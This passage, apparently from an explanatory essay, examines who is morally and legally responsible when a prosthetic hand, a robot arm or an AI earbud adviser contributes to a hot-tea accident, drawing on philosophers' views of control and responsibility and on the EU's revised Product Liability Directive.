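| Evans, Robbins and Bryson | Ruth chose the end | The maker chose when the hand should grasp unprompted | Ruth chose to squeeze, and others set the adviser's aims |
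| Shneiderman | Good design, if she can see the force rising | Bad design, because it bypassed her | Good design only if she can check the advice |
| Nyholm | Ruth supervised the hand | Whoever could monitor and update the hand supervised it | The maker supervised the adviser, and Ruth made the decision |
| Joint agent | Ruth and the hand spilled the tea | Ruth and the hand spilled the tea | Ruth, the hand and the earbud spilled the tea |
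| Fischer and Ravizza | Ruth had guidance control | Ruth lacked guidance control | Ruth had guidance control but poor information |
| Matthias | No gap | A gap, if nobody could have predicted the grasp | Possibly a gap for the advice, but not for the squeeze |

After Ruth starts the grip, two seconds is enough time for her to stop it, but only if she notices the problem. She cannot feel the cup and may be looking at her colleague. If she saw the cup buckle and carried on, she was careless. If the hand measured the rising force but did not warn her, the maker deserves part of the blame, even though she gave the command.

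When the software starts the grip, the wearer has no time to react, so she can be responsible only for something she did earlier. Perhaps the hand had grabbed objects unprompted the previous week, and she had ignored the maker's advice to switch off automatic grasping near hot drinks. Otherwise, the maker is the better candidate for responsibility. It may not have foreseen this particular mistake, but it could have foreseen that software that predicts people's intentions would sometimes be wrong. It could have limited the hand to a light touch until she confirmed the grasp.

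The joint-agent view works badly for this version. It makes Ruth a party to something she neither started nor could have stopped, apparently because the hand was attached to her, and so turns her into a moral crumple zone.

Ruth will probably feel terrible anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own and feels a kind of regret that a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret. It can be a decent response to being involved in a harm, and her colleague should not treat it as an admission of fault.

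When Ruth follows the earbud's advice, she squeezes the cup intentionally, much as a driver pulls out intentionally after a passenger says the road is clear. The driver and passenger may share the blame, and so may Ruth and those responsible for the earbud. Ruth's share is larger if she could easily have looked at the cup, and smaller if she had to act at once on advice that had been right for months. The maker can expect wearers to follow bad advice, since participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted most of the wrong answers an assistant gave them. Ruth may feel less responsible because a voice told her to squeeze, but that feeling does not reduce her share of the blame.

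The hand could have protected Ruth from the earbud. *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* describes a rule proposed by Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, under which a system acts on a person's immediate reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. Ruth's immediate reason was to stop the cup slipping, but she also wanted not to burn anyone. Under this rule, the hand should not have squeezed a full paper cup that hard. This would have reduced her control over her fingers but served what she wanted overall. But the software would have to identify which wish mattered more to her, and she would need a way to overrule it if it got this wrong.

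### The same accident with a robot arm

Suppose the same software runs a robot arm on the kitchen counter. Ruth operates it with the same muscle signals, sees the cup equally well and has the same time to stop the grip. She is as careless as before if she starts the grip and ignores the buckling cup, and she has the same chance to question bad advice before following it.

If the software starts the grip, the moral judgement is also the same whether Ruth is wearing the hand or the arm is across the room. But if the worn hand grabbed a cup while she was talking, people might suspect her at once, while few would if the separate arm did it. They would suspect her because the hand is attached to her, which has no bearing on who started the grip.

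Changing the device would usually bring some real differences. Ruth's employer might own the arm on the counter, and would then be responsible for maintaining it and for putting it where people stand with hot drinks. It would also be easier to blame Ruth for leaving the arm on than for leaving her prosthetic hand on, because switching off the prosthetic whenever someone is nearby would mean giving up the use of a hand.

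Other differences could increase her responsibility for the worn hand. She takes it into crowded trains and other people's kitchens, and after several years she may know its faults better than anyone. But an employee who used the same robot arm every day could know that arm's faults just as well. Ownership, knowledge of the device and what the user loses by switching it off could all affect responsibility, whether the device is on the body or separate from it.

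### Who pays under European law

Even if nobody deserves blame, the colleague may need money for medical treatment. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses this narrower issue of compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. National negligence laws will still determine whether Ruth herself has to pay.

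Under the revised directive, software counts as a product whether it comes inside a device or runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it took reasonable care. The colleague would have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once she shows it is likely.

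A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer may therefore be liable for dangerous behavior even if the hand learned it in the customer's home.

The same applies to updates. Suppose Ruth buys her hand in January 2027, and in June the maker sends an update that doubles the strength of the grip. If the hand crushes a cup in July, the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the hand was safe in January, because it controlled the update. The maker can also be liable for failing to provide an update the hand needed to remain safe, but it would have a defence if it had provided the update and Ruth had not installed it.

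How much the maker of a defective hand owes also depends on who is burned. If the tea burns the colleague, the directive does not let the maker pay her less because Ruth reacted too slowly, though national law may let it recover some of the money from Ruth. If the tea burns Ruth, a court can reduce her compensation for her own carelessness.

Matthias's gap could reappear through one of the exceptions. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states may restrict this defence. Its value to makers of learning devices will depend on whether courts ask if anyone could have discovered the particular mistake, or only the general risk of such mistakes.

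The directive has no separate liability rule for devices on the body, but its preamble notes that people may expect especially high safety from life-sustaining medical devices. This follows a 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that a pacemaker or an implantable defibrillator could count as defective if it belonged to a group with a potential defect, even if nobody had found a fault in that particular device. The court's reason was how badly a failure could harm the patient, and a faulty external ventilator could be just as dangerous.

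Spoken advice is the least certain case. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The revised directive also distinguishes information from software, but an earbud that composes advice provides both. If Ruth's earbud tells her to squeeze a full cup, a court will have to decide whether the defect lies in the software that produced the sentence or only in the sentence.
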